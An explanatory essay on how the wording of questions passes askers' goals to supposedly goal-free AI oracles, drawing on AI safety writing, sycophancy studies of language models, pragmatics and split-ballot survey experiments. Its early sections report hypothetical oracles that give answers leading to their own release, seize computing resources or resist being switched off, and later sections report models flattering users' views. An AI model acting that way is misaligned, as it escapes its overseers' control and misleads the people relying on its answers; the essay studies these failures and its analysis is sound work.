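# How the wording of questions passes the asker's goals to an AI oracle that is meant to have none

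## What an AI oracle is, and in what sense it could have no goals

An AI oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. It doesn't send emails, move money or run machinery. Researchers in AI safety proposed the design as a way to use a very capable system without letting it act on the world, and some people have wanted to go further and build an oracle with no goals of its own. But the people who question it have goals, which can reach the oracle through the wording of their questions.

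Suppose a town has an old road bridge and three residents ask an oracle what to do about it. One asks, "Should the town close the dangerous old bridge?" Her neighbour asks, "Should the town cut off the east bank by closing the bridge?" A shopkeeper asks whether it would be better to close the bridge at night or at weekends. All three questions depend on the same facts, such as how much weight the steel can carry, how many people cross, how long the detour is and what a repair would cost. But "dangerous" favours closing the bridge, "cut off" favours keeping it open, and the shopkeeper will probably get an answer about part-time closure whatever condition the bridge is in. Only experiments can show how much such wording affects an oracle's answers in practice.

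The *asker* is the person, organisation or program that puts questions to the oracle. The *content* of a question consists of the facts that would settle it. The *frame* is everything in the query that could change while the content stays the same, including the choice and order of words, the options offered, and any opinion the asker states.

*Steering* is a change in the answer that the frame causes but that no evidence in the frame justifies. If a resident adds that an inspector found cracks on Tuesday, the oracle ought to lean towards closing the bridge, and that shift is not steering because the cracks are evidence. The word "dangerous" alone is a less clear case, since people usually have some reason for calling a bridge dangerous. But it is weak evidence, and an oracle that changed its answer from "no" to "yes" because of it would be giving it far too much weight.

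The *effective objective* is the aim that best describes which outcomes the oracle's answers favour when people use them, wherever that aim came from. This working definition doesn't describe what goes on inside the machine. If the town clerk puts every road question in the "cut off" form for five years, the answers will tend to keep roads open. Although no engineer built it in, "keep the traffic moving" may then describe the answers better than "tell the town the truth about its bridges".

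### The proposal and the quarrel over goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to the entry of that name on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the argument. (In computer science, an oracle is a black box that instantly solves a decision problem or computes a function, as a commenter on Arbital's *Oracle* points out.) *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), discusses the idea more fully. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed, and that solving this in general had turned out harder than people expected. An AI that acts only by answering questions looked like a narrower problem. They examined physical confinement, ways to check an oracle's accuracy, and the psychological weaknesses of the humans reading its answers, whom it might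 persuade. According to LessWrong's summary, they concluded that an oracle is probably safer than a system free to act.

Restricting what a system can do does not change its goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, show this with a deliberately pessimistic model. Their oracle maximises a reward, at least one of its possible answers would eventually lead to its release, and release would bring it more reward than anything else. An intelligent oracle in that position would give such an answer. This raises the question of whether an oracle could be built without goals.

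Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued that an oracle would need goals. He complained that people who reinvent the oracle idea tend to start by claiming that it "wouldn't need any goals at all". He replied that nearly all possible responses to any question are wrong, so to give a right one reliably, a system has to decide what information to get, which methods to try and, in the superintelligent case he had in mind, how to improve its own code. He counts this selection towards a narrow target as having a goal, whatever word one prefers. People overlook this because answering questions feels effortless to them. Someone who glances at a watch and says "seven thirty" does not notice wanting anything, though owning a watch and reading it took a good deal of learning and purpose.

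If an oracle's goal is to give correct answers, other things become useful for reaching it, above all computing power. LessWrong's entry describes an extreme case in which an oracle turns all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to answer a hard question more accurately, and kills everyone in the process.

In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Joar Skalse (2019) argued that the word "optimiser" covers two different things. One is a program that solves an optimisation problem, such as a linear-programming solver that works out the most profitable way to fill a backpack. The other is a person, or a learning agent in a game, that pushes its surroundings towards some state. Skalse compared a computer that solves very large linear programs with one that also tries to stop people from switching it off, and noted that the first might even be the better solver. He argued that parts of Yudkowsky's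 essay conflated the two senses, as did a passage of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which software looking for a solution finds a plan that begins with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating humans who might interrupt.

Skalse seems right about the logic. Yudkowsky's argument shows that good answers take powerful search, but leaves open whether the searching system has any goal for what happens after the answer. A strong searcher need not steer the world, but it still might. One commenter on Skalse's post observed that the training procedure can change a system from outside, so that a system that only searches early in training becomes something more later. Another imagined an optimiser that looks for the program that will produce an answer fastest, and picks one that hacks a bank account to buy extra hardware because that program finishes sooner. Steven Byrnes (2019) argued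 in *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* that oracles were worth pursuing, and a reader objected that nobody knows how to build one that isn't secretly an agent. Byrnes answered that his post had assumed a solution to that problem, and he has since added a note that the post does not reflect his current thinking.

The most developed reply to Yudkowsky is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the worry that accuracy is a goal like any other and would lead to the same dangerous subgoals. It answers that a predictor can be trained on a fixed set of data and rewarded only for matching it, so interfering with the world to make a forecast come true would not improve its score. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation where Bengio works, illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil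 and has to predict Brazil's result. The footballer can be right by predicting a defeat and throwing the game, but a forecaster scored only on past seasons has no such incentive. The predictor in the 2026 paper is the core of a design called Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) had described as a machine with no persistent goals. Bengio and his co-authors argue that, if training behaves as they assume, accuracy does not require a preference about how the world turns out.

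### Three things "goal-free" can mean

In these arguments, "goal-free" sometimes describes the oracle, sometimes its training, and sometimes how it treats its users. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

An oracle might have *no preferences over outcomes*. By LawZero's minimal test, a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way. An oracle that doesn't care in this sense would give the same estimate of the bridge's strength however the town was going to use the estimate.

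Or there might be *no reward for the effects of answers*. The clearest case is the counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke. On most occasions the system shuts the oracle down with zero reward, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. Occasionally, with some small probability, an "erasure" happens: nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic process waits for the true value and scores the answer against it. The reward is

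R = I × S(F, o)

where *o* is the answer, *F* is the quantity in question, *S* is a scoring rule that pays best on average for an honest estimate, and *I* is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The answer can earn something only when no human reads it, so persuading a human earns nothing. This oracle is still a reward maximiser. Armstrong and O'Rourke did not remove its preferences. They arranged matters so that it could not satisfy them by influencing its readers.

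The remaining claim is that the oracle has *no tilt towards any asker*. Two people who ask about the same content and supply the same evidence get the same answer, whatever else they wrote. With A(c, f) for the answer to content *c* in frame *f*, this says that

A(c, f) = A(c, g)

for any two frames *f* and *g* that carry the same evidence. Where a system's answers vary by chance, A stands for the probabilities of its possible answers. Steering is a failure of this equation.

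An oracle can have no preferences and get no reward for the effects of its answers, yet still give answers that favour the asker's goals. Suppose a crude oracle is just a table of counts, taken from a century of council minutes, showing how often the answer was "yes" when a question contained the word "dangerous" and how often when it contained "cut off". When a resident asks about a bridge, the table returns the more common answer for the words she used. It has no preferences about bridges, and nobody rewards it for what the town does next. But if past councils tended to go along with the wording of the motion in front of them, a resident who writes "dangerous" gets a yes and her neighbour who writes "cut off" gets a no. The table favours each asker's wording because it accurately records how councils answered.

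### The same gap in language models

Language models are far more capable than a table of counts, but their training starts in a similar way. In pretraining, developers have the model predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and adjust its internal numbers to make the actual text more probable. The result is called a base model. When it answers a question, it is only continuing the text so far with something likely to come next.

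Developers then usually train the model on example instructions with good responses, and after that tune it on human ratings. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. The developers then adjust the model to make the preferred kind more likely, either directly from the pairs or using a second model trained to predict the ratings.

A chatbot that has been through this last stage fails the no-reward condition, because it was rewarded for winning raters' approval, which is an effect of its answers. Bengio and colleagues blame such tuning for some of the problems with present systems. A base model, which has not had this tuning, meets the condition, because its training text is fixed and nothing in pretraining depends on the effects of its answers. It is less certain that a base model also lacks preferences, since Bengio and colleagues think that learning to imitate human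 writing plausibly means learning to imitate human drives.

A language model used as an oracle still defers to the asker. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its answers to the asker's views or wishes at the expense of accuracy. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each question alone, then again with an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and compared the probabilities the model gave to the options. Their measure, the "push", is how much the added sentence reduces the lead of the model's own answer, on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model first gives 60% to its own answer and 20% to the wrong option named in the sentence, then 45% and 30% once the sentence is added. The ratio between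 the two falls from 3 to 1.5, a push of log 3 − log 1.5, or about 0.69. The model's top answer stays the same, so a count of changed answers would miss this effect.

Every base model in the study deferred to claims in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable source's did. A specialist's word is evidence, so part of this effect, like that of the inspector's cracks, is not steering. Opinions are a cleaner test of steering. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions in politics, philosophy or language research. Random choice would match the user's side about half the time. Among answers that took a clear side, the three base models sided with the user 71 to 72% of the time, and the finished versions 92 to 94%. A user's background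 is poor evidence on a question of philosophy, so most of this tendency looks like steering.

Studies disagree on how much the later stages add. Yang and colleagues found that tuning on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that agreement more than doubled at that stage in one model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Yao and colleagues found two behaviors with different origins, which may explain some of the disagreement. Deference to a claim in the prompt is already present after pretraining. Dropping a correct answer merely because the user objects is largely absent from base models but appears in every version with later training. The early deference alone bears on the meaning of "goal-free", because it appears in models that nobody had rewarded for their effects on anyone.

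People already treat finished chatbots as oracles, whatever their makers intended. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) concerns people who rely on them for subjective personal questions. In one of its tests, a model had to pick which of three goals the user had before it responded. The three commercial models picked a fast answer as the user's goal in about half of cases, while most of the open models did so in fewer than one in ten.

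Even an oracle with no bias at all could give answers that serve one side. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if both pick the right place. Without help, each can expect half. If the oracle truthfully tells one player where the treasure is and the other has to guess, the informed player's expected share rises to three quarters. If both hear the answer, each can again expect half. The oracle would have told either player the same thing, so the advantage comes from who got to ask, not from any favouritism in the answer. The definition of the effective objective therefore covers how people use the answers as well as the answers themselves.

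## Finding the goal inside a question

One way to find the asker's goal in a question is to write a plainer question about the same facts and see what it leaves out. For example, an imaginary migraine tablet halves the number of attacks. It gives one person in 200 a severe rash, nearly always in the first two months, and people who stop taking it overnight often have a week of worse attacks. The plainest question would be "What does this tablet do to people, and how often?" Hardly anyone writes that, and people instead ask whether the tablet is safe, which tablet is best, or how to be off it by Friday. What they add to the plain question comes from them, not from the tablet's chemistry.

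### Five routes into the answer

"Should I take it in the morning or at night?" has two answers, and in both she takes the tablet. "Should I take it, and if so when?" also allows the answer "don't". The shopkeeper's question about closing the bridge at night or at weekends similarly assumed that the bridge would close. What a question takes for granted is its *presupposition*, and listeners often accept one that nobody has established. Warstadt (2022), in *Presupposition Triggering Reflects Pragmatic Reasoning About Utterance Utility*, explains this as reasoning about the speaker. Listeners assume that people try to say useful things, so they work out what the speaker must think they both already believe, and may change their own beliefs to match. An asker can guard against this by writing down what has to be true for any of the offered answers to make sense, and checking whether anybody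 knows it.

Words like "best" and "safe" depend on a standard. If she asks how many people in 1,000 get a severe rash, the oracle can answer five, but if she asks "Is it safe?", it also has to choose a cut-off. Five in 1,000 is safe if the cut-off is ten and unsafe if it is one, so the answer can change from yes to no even when the oracle's estimate of the risk stays the same. "Best" is even less specific, because the best tablet could mean the one with the fewest attacks, the fewest side effects or the lowest price. If she doesn't say which she means, the oracle has to guess, probably from the rest of what she wrote.

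A question can also set a target by naming an outcome and asking how to bring it about, as a *means-end question* does. A patient who asks "Should I keep taking this tablet?" could be told to continue or to stop. But if she asks "How do I get off this tablet by Friday?", nearly every direct reply will give a way of stopping by Friday, and the fact that the tablet halves her attacks no longer seems relevant.

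A question can also reveal the asker's opinion. If she asks "I'm sure this tablet is making me sick. Is it?" instead of "Does this tablet cause nausea?", she shows which reply she expects. Grammar alone can do this. As *Simplifying the evidential condition on asking polar questions* explains, "Did Mo sing?" and "Didn't Mo sing?" have the same two possible answers, but "Didn't Mo sing?" only sounds right from someone who already believed that Mo sang. Even a plain yes-or-no question reveals a little about the expected answer. *Polar questions in Dutch Sign Language (NGT)* discusses a principle called "Avoid Reverse", by which cooperative speakers word such questions so that the listener is unlikely to have to contradict them. If people usually follow it, "yes" is the expected reply before anyone has looked at the facts.

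Finally, a question can reveal what the asker plans to do. "Is it dangerous?" and "Is it safe?" are about the same rash and headaches, but they may tend to come from people with different plans, and a helpful answerer may guess the plan and pick facts to suit it. This route is the hardest to spot because it doesn't require the asker to state an opinion or list options, or the answerer to say anything false.

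### How an answerer works out a purpose

A customer at a hotel bar asks, "Do you have iced tea?" The bar has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay. "No" would be a complete answer, but a good bartender mentions a drink the customer didn't ask about, saying something like "No, but we have iced coffee."

Psychologists have studied this habit for decades. *Why do you ask?*, by Hawkins, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, describes a 1979 experiment in which researchers telephoned liquor merchants and asked, "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" Only the apparent purpose of the call varied. Some callers began by saying that they wanted to buy some bourbon, and others by saying that they had $5 to spend. Merchants gave a bare yes or no significantly more often to the callers with $5, and more often told the other callers the exact price.

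*Relevant answers to polar questions* (Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a mathematical model, and *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke, 2025) set out its steps. The asker has a *decision problem*, *D*, made up of her options, the possible states of the world, her beliefs about which state is actual, and a number for how good each option would be in each state. The customer's *D* is the problem of what to drink. The bartender can't see *D* and has only the question, *q*.

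The bartender begins by imagining a literal-minded colleague who only ever says yes or no. What would a customer with each possible *D* ask such a person? Someone who wanted iced coffee would simply ask for iced coffee, so a question about iced tea is a sign that the customer wants iced tea. The bartender then reasons backwards from the question to the decision problem with Bayes' rule:

P(D | q) ∝ P(q | D) P(D)

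P(D) is how likely each decision problem was before the customer spoke, and P(q | D) is how often people with that problem choose this question. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so we multiply the two for each *D* and then scale the results to add up to one.

Last, the bartender scores each true reply *r*:

score(r) = (1 − β) × information(r) + β × V(r) − cost(r)

V(r) is how well the customer's decision is likely to turn out once she has heard the reply, averaged over the decision problems she might have. Information(r) measures how much the reply tells her about the world in general, β sets the balance between the two, and longer replies score lower. The higher a reply scores, the more often the bartender gives it. Apart from a preference for short, informative replies, the only preferences in this calculation are the customer's. An answerer with no aims of its own would therefore still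 choose its words by how well they served the customer's aims.

P(q | D) also depends on what else the asker could have asked. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which a dalmatian, a poodle, a cat and a whale were hidden behind four gates. The asker wanted to find one of them but could ask only "dalmatian?", "dog?", "pet?" or "animal?", and the answerer could open one gate. When the question was "dog?", people strongly preferred to show the poodle, not the dalmatian, because anyone looking for the dalmatian would have asked for it by name. A model that infers the goal this way correlated with people's choices at 0.95, compared with 0.80 for a model that uses only the question's literal meaning.

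The bar scene comes from Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023), in *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*. They gave 162 people four of 30 such scenes each and asked them to reply in their own words. In 52% of the replies, people offered only the one relevant alternative, such as the iced coffee. In 20% they said no and suggested nothing, in 18% they included something similar but less useful, such as soda, and in 10% they listed everything the bar had, while almost nobody offered only the Chardonnay.

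The model gets most of this right. According to Linglib, a code library that includes a version of it, the published model predicted the relevant alternative in 62% of replies, a bare no in 22% and the similar item in 14%. It predicted a full list in under 1%, so it doesn't account well for the tenth of people who gave one. In Linglib's simplified version, the full list is the most useful reply for the customer, but it scores lower overall because the penalty for naming three drinks is three times the penalty for naming one.

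A second experiment in the 2023 paper, with 130 people, is evidence that people don't just name whatever is most like iced tea. It kept the question and the available items the same and changed only the asker's situation. In an example from Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins's *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, a friend asks, "Do you have a blanket?" You have bubble wrap, a pillow, a sleeping bag and a carpet to spare. The sleeping bag is the useful thing to mention if she is having people to stay, and the bubble wrap if she has a large mirror to pack. Across the scenes, people's suggestions changed with the asker's purpose, and only 10% of replies offered the item that was most similar in the abstract to the one requested.

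People's own explanations also support this, though less firmly. Tsvilodub and colleagues asked 50 people why a reply like the bartender's made sense. In 43% of the explanations, people mentioned the asker's goals or wishes, and in another 20% they mentioned features useful for those goals. In 21%, they mentioned only general similarity. The researchers describe these results as mild support.

These findings are about people, and a language model might produce similar replies in some other way. But a model can plainly judge what would serve an asker's goal. When the same researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, rate how useful each item would be to someone who wanted a different one, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.92.

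### Two wordings and two purposes

Back to the migraine tablet. Suppose half of the people who ask about it are thinking of stopping and half are thinking of starting. Of those who want to stop, 80% ask "Is it dangerous?" and the rest ask "Is it safe?" Of those who want to start, 30% ask whether it's dangerous and 70% whether it's safe. Bayes' rule then gives

P(stopping | "dangerous") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 73%

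P(stopping | "safe") = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 22%

One word has moved the oracle's estimate of her plans by about fifty percentage points.

Suppose the oracle picks the most useful true reply, and a short reply has room for one fact. The warning about stopping overnight is worth 10 to someone about to stop and 1 to someone about to start. The warning about the rash is worth 8 to a starter and 2 to a stopper, who has probably been on the tablet for more than two months. After "Is it dangerous?", the stopping warning is worth 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 1, or about 7.5, and the rash warning is worth about 3.6. After "Is it safe?", the values are 3.0 and 6.7.

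So the woman who asks if the tablet is dangerous reads, "It can be. Stopping overnight often brings a week of worse attacks, so cut the dose slowly." If she had asked whether it was safe, she would have read, "For most people, yes. Watch for a rash in the first two months." Both replies are true, and each helps her do what the oracle infers she already plans to do. Neither mentions that the tablet halves the number of attacks, the fact most likely to change her mind if she wants to stop.

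That omission comes from an assumption about *D*. If the oracle assumes she is deciding *how* to stop, the tablet's benefit has no value to her, but if it assumes she is deciding *whether* to stop, the benefit might be the most valuable fact of all. An answerer can follow the formula perfectly and still serve a goal she hasn't settled on, because it listed her options too narrowly.

The result also depends on the other inputs. If only one asker in ten is thinking of stopping, the word "dangerous" raises the chance from 10% to only 23%, and the rash warning is still the better reply. If a program writes every query from a template that contains "dangerous", the oracle would be wrong to infer anything about anybody's plans from the word. And if adding a second sentence is very little trouble, the oracle can give both warnings and the benefit, so what the asker learns hardly depends on her purpose.

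### The case that frames carry real information

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie give a strong reason why a good oracle shouldn't ignore the frame altogether. Experiments on framing usually present two descriptions that are *logically equivalent*, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. For example, a treatment with 80% survival after five years has 20% mortality. People like the treatment better when they hear about survival, and researchers have often called that irrational. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie argue that for the preference to be irrational, the descriptions must also be *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can't learn anything relevant to the choice from which wording the speaker picked.

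The argument is Bayes' rule again. Suppose a speaker has two wordings, A and B, and is more likely to use A when some background condition *C* holds:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

It follows that P(C | "A") > P(C | "B"), so someone who hears "A" should think *C* more likely than someone who hears "B" does. If *C* matters to the decision, the two listeners have good reason to decide differently.

Speakers tend to mention whatever has turned up more often than they expected. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe an experiment in which people rolled a black-and-white die six times and described the result. When black came up three times, 83% described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five. Similarly, a doctor who talks about mortality may well have seen more deaths than usual. Listeners pick up on these choices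 too. In another experiment, people were given a full glass and an empty one, and were asked to pour water between them and set down either a "half-full" or a "half-empty" cup. They set down the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup.

People's wording can also reveal their preferences. In another of their experiments, people read about a disease expected to kill 600 and chose between a programme certain to save 200 of them and a gamble. They then described both options to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described that programme by the lives it would save, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

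A listener can notice what a wording implies and still reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which make boys the standard of comparison. In one experiment, 597 people read a report containing such sentences and then said which sex was naturally better at maths. Some later cited the sentences as an influence on their judgement. Among those who didn't, 77% chose boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. Among those who did, the figures were 51% and 29%. People who were better at inferring a speaker's belief from such sentences were more likely to be swayed. But those who cited the sentences were swayed less, even though they were at least as good at inferring the belief. Holmes and colleagues think these people inferred the message and then discounted it, though they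 admit that the evidence is indirect.

In the framing experiments, the speaker may know something the listener doesn't, but an oracle usually knows more than the person asking. The woman with the migraines knows far less about rash rates than the oracle does, so her word "dangerous" is very weak evidence about rashes. It is much better evidence of what she fears, what she has read and what she is thinking of doing.

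Sher and McKenzie report an experiment in which people tested a made-up hypothesis about genes and personality, worded in one of two logically equivalent ways. People tended to count an observation as the strongest support if the hypothesis had mentioned it. That is sensible when they know nothing else, because people usually phrase hypotheses in terms of rare events, and two rare things occurring together is better evidence than two common ones doing so. But when the hypotheses were about familiar things, and the researchers reminded people which events were rare, the wording had virtually no effect. People who already know which events are rare have no reason to infer it from the wording. An oracle that knows the rash rate ought to behave like the people who got the reminder.

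### Answering the question she should have asked

If a question is evidence about the asker, perhaps a very capable oracle should use it to work out what she needs. Ozzie Gooen (2021) argues for something like this in *Beyond Questions & Answers*. He distinguishes the question a person asks from the "enlightened" question she would have asked with more information and insight. He also distinguishes the best *answer* to a question from the best *response*, which is the one that helps her most.

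Gooen's example is someone who asks for the best way to get to a dentist's appointment. "Take Route 83 at 6:30pm" answers the question. "Your dentist is sick, so the appointment will be cancelled" answers the enlightened question, the one the asker should have asked. An oracle that aimed only to be useful might instead suggest borrowing a generator, because a power cut is coming. Gooen thinks answerers should generally look for the enlightened question, and should ignore the question altogether if that would help the asker more. He adds that today it is almost always best to attempt a good answer, since askers often know things about their own situation that the answerer doesn't. He expects that if answerers got good enough, people would stop asking questions, and a very powerful oracle would become a feed of unrequested information.

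The dentist's illness is a fact about the content, and it shows that the question assumed something false. Any oracle should mention it, whatever the asker wants. But to recommend the generator, the oracle has to estimate what would make the asker's life go better and choose its words to bring that about. By then the question hardly limits what the oracle says. The oracle has taken on her goals, or its own guess at them, and she may never have stated them. Gooen notes that an answerer might think a non-answer would serve people better when they would rather have the answer. He expects such conflicts to be rare but possibly important.

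This gives an oracle that is meant to have no goals a reason to stop at the dentist. It can correct a false assumption using knowledge of the world, but to improve on someone's purpose it needs a view of what she ought to want.

### Telling a fair response from steering

An oracle is right to respond to a question's frame when the wording gives it new information, and when it changes only the parts of its answer that the information affects, by no more than the information justifies. Any change in the answer beyond that counts as steering.

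In practice, the main task is to work out whether the wording is evidence about the content of the question or about the asker's purpose. Evidence about the content, such as the inspector's cracks or a rash the woman has noticed on her own arm, can change the oracle's estimate of the facts. Evidence about her purpose can change which facts come first, how much detail they get and what advice follows, but it can't change the rash rate, because the rate doesn't depend on why she wants to know it. Her plans therefore can't justify answering "about one in 50" to "Is it dangerous?" and "about one in 200" to "Is it safe?"

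The rarity experiment suggests a way to check, which is to state whatever the wording hinted at in both versions of the question and ask again. For example, the asker could write "I'm thinking of stopping this tablet. Is it dangerous?" and "I'm thinking of stopping this tablet. Is it safe?" The oracle no longer has to guess her plans, so both answers should give the same figures and warnings. The yes or no may still differ, because "dangerous" and "safe" are opposites. If the facts still differ, the word itself is causing the difference. The same check works for a stated opinion if both versions include the asker's reasons for it.

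Selection is harder to judge, because an oracle can leave out a fact without saying anything false. After "Is it dangerous?", the chance that she is thinking of starting is still 27%, so an oracle that has room for a second sentence but leaves out the rash is treating a good guess as a certainty. Another useful test is whether a reader of either reply would get the same idea of how much good and harm the tablet does. The two short replies about the tablet fail this test. Both could pass if they began with the same three figures, for the attacks, the rash and the effect of stopping overnight, and then gave advice for someone about to stop or start.

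## Choosing the words: what survey experiments found

Survey researchers test the effect of wording with a *split-ballot experiment*. They divide a sample at random, ask each half a different version of the question, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold much the same opinions, so any difference too big to be luck comes from the wording. Asking one person both versions would reveal little, because people remember their first answer and try to be consistent. Someone who has just told an interviewer that a tablet is dangerous probably won't say a minute later that it is safe.

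How big that is depends on the sample. If a share p₁ of the n₁ people in one half give some answer, and a share p₂ of the n₂ people in the other half do, then luck will produce a difference larger than

1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

only about one time in 20. Take an experiment in the 1985 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, about whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. As Smith reported in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987), 64.7% of 762 people said "too little" about "assistance to the poor", but only 19.3% of 719 people said so about "welfare". The gap is 45 points and the formula gives 4.5, so luck is not a serious explanation. A gap of three points is another matter. On an evenly divided question, it would take more than 2,000 people in each half to be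 confident of it.

A split ballot can't show which half of the sample gave better answers. If the question is about a fact, researchers can compare both halves' answers with the truth, but they can't do this with opinions about welfare spending.

### Forbidding and not allowing

In 1940 the pollster Elmo Roper asked one group of Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and another group whether it should forbid them. Donald Rugg published the results in 1941. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports that 62% said no to allowing the speeches, but only 46% said yes to forbidding them. Other accounts, such as *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, give 75% and 54%, apparently because they leave out people with no opinion. By either set of figures, many Americans would have said no to either question.

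Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the test three times in the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), which is still the main collection of such experiments. Americans had become more tolerant by then. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), nearly 80% opposed forbidding the speeches but only about 55% favoured allowing them, so the gap was as wide as before.

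Klein and colleagues put the two questions to about 6,300 people in 36 samples. They reported a significant difference in 35 of the samples and an effect far larger than Rugg's. The size is hard to believe, because their test statistic implies that the two halves differed by at least 65 points, about three times the gap in 1940. Comparing the share of people who said yes to "allow" with the share who said yes to "forbid" could produce such a number. If 85% of people favour free speech and everyone answers consistently, 85% will say yes to the first question and 15% to the second, a gap of 70 points with no wording effect. If the analysts made this comparison, their result is little evidence about the two verbs.

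Bregje Holleman's meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), is a better guide. She combined all the forbid/allow research since 1940 and found that people generally say "no, don't forbid" more often than "yes, allow". The effect was large on average but varied enormously between experiments. Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, add that we should expect some future experiments to show the opposite.

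Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more obvious. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, looked instead at indifferent people, who want neither to ban the speeches nor to endorse them and so say no to both questions. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this. Holleman then ran ten experiments on what people mean by their answers, described in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006). She concluded that people with similar opinions convert them into a yes or no differently depending on the verb. A yes to either question sounds extreme, which puts off moderates, but that was only part of the explanation. Answers to "allow" questions are also vaguer, because a person who won't "allow" something might want a law against it or might just not want to approve of it.

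The verb may also affect how much people's opinions change when they read arguments afterwards. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments, with 655 people in all, in which participants read arguments for and against things such as barbecues in public parks. Their opinions shifted more when the question was about forbidding something than when it was about allowing it. The paper suggests that this could matter for referendums, where someone has to choose the verb before the campaign starts.

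### Different names for the same spending

The gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" has lasted for decades. Smith (2006), in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004*, pooled 15 rounds of the General Social Survey, with about 29,300 people, and found that the gap stayed between 38 and 47 points. AP-NORC (2020) reports 62% for assistance to the poor and 19% for welfare in 2014, almost the same as in 1985.

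Other pairs in the same experiment had much smaller effects. The last column of the table is the percentage who said "too little" under the usual wording minus the percentage who said it under the alternative.

| Usual wording | Alternative | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Assistance to the poor | −43.7 |
| Solving the problems of the big cities | Assistance to big cities | +26.3 |
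| Halting the rising crime rate | Law enforcement | +10.2 |
| Improving the condition of blacks | Assistance to blacks | +7.0 |
| Dealing with drug addiction | Drug rehabilitation | +6.4 |
| Improving and protecting the nation's health | Health | +1.0 |
| The military, armaments, and defense | National defense | −0.7 |
| Space exploration program | Space exploration | +0.1 |

Wording a question about spending as a promise to solve a problem usually wins more support than naming a budget, but it made almost no difference for health. The wording "halting the rising crime rate" also implies that crime is rising. Crime fell during the 1990s, and the advantage of that wording shrank. Smith suggests that more people may have noticed that the implication was false, though he couldn't test this.

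In his 1987 paper, Smith tested whether "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are two frames for the same content by checking what else respondents believed. Racial attitudes were linked to answers about the poor just as strongly as to answers about welfare, which counts against the popular theory that "welfare" was a code word for race. But in most years, people who opposed welfare spending were more likely to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed spending on the poor were, if anything, slightly less likely to. Smith concluded that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy as well as need. The two halves of the sample were therefore judging slightly different things, so some of the 44 points isn't steering in the strict sense. An asker who wants to cut the programmes can still choose "welfare" and get a majority without lying.

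The word "welfare" doesn't have this effect in every question. In 2024 the polling firm YouGov asked half its respondents about "government welfare", such as who receives it, and asked the other half the same questions about "government assistance". It found no significant difference in their answers. This doesn't contradict Smith, because neither phrase mentions the poor, and asking how well a programme works is different from asking how much to spend on it. But it does mean that knowing "welfare" is a loaded word isn't enough to predict how much it will change the answers to another question. Schuman and Presser were similarly surprised to find, by Effortmark's account, that people treated "abortion" and "ending a pregnancy" as equivalent.

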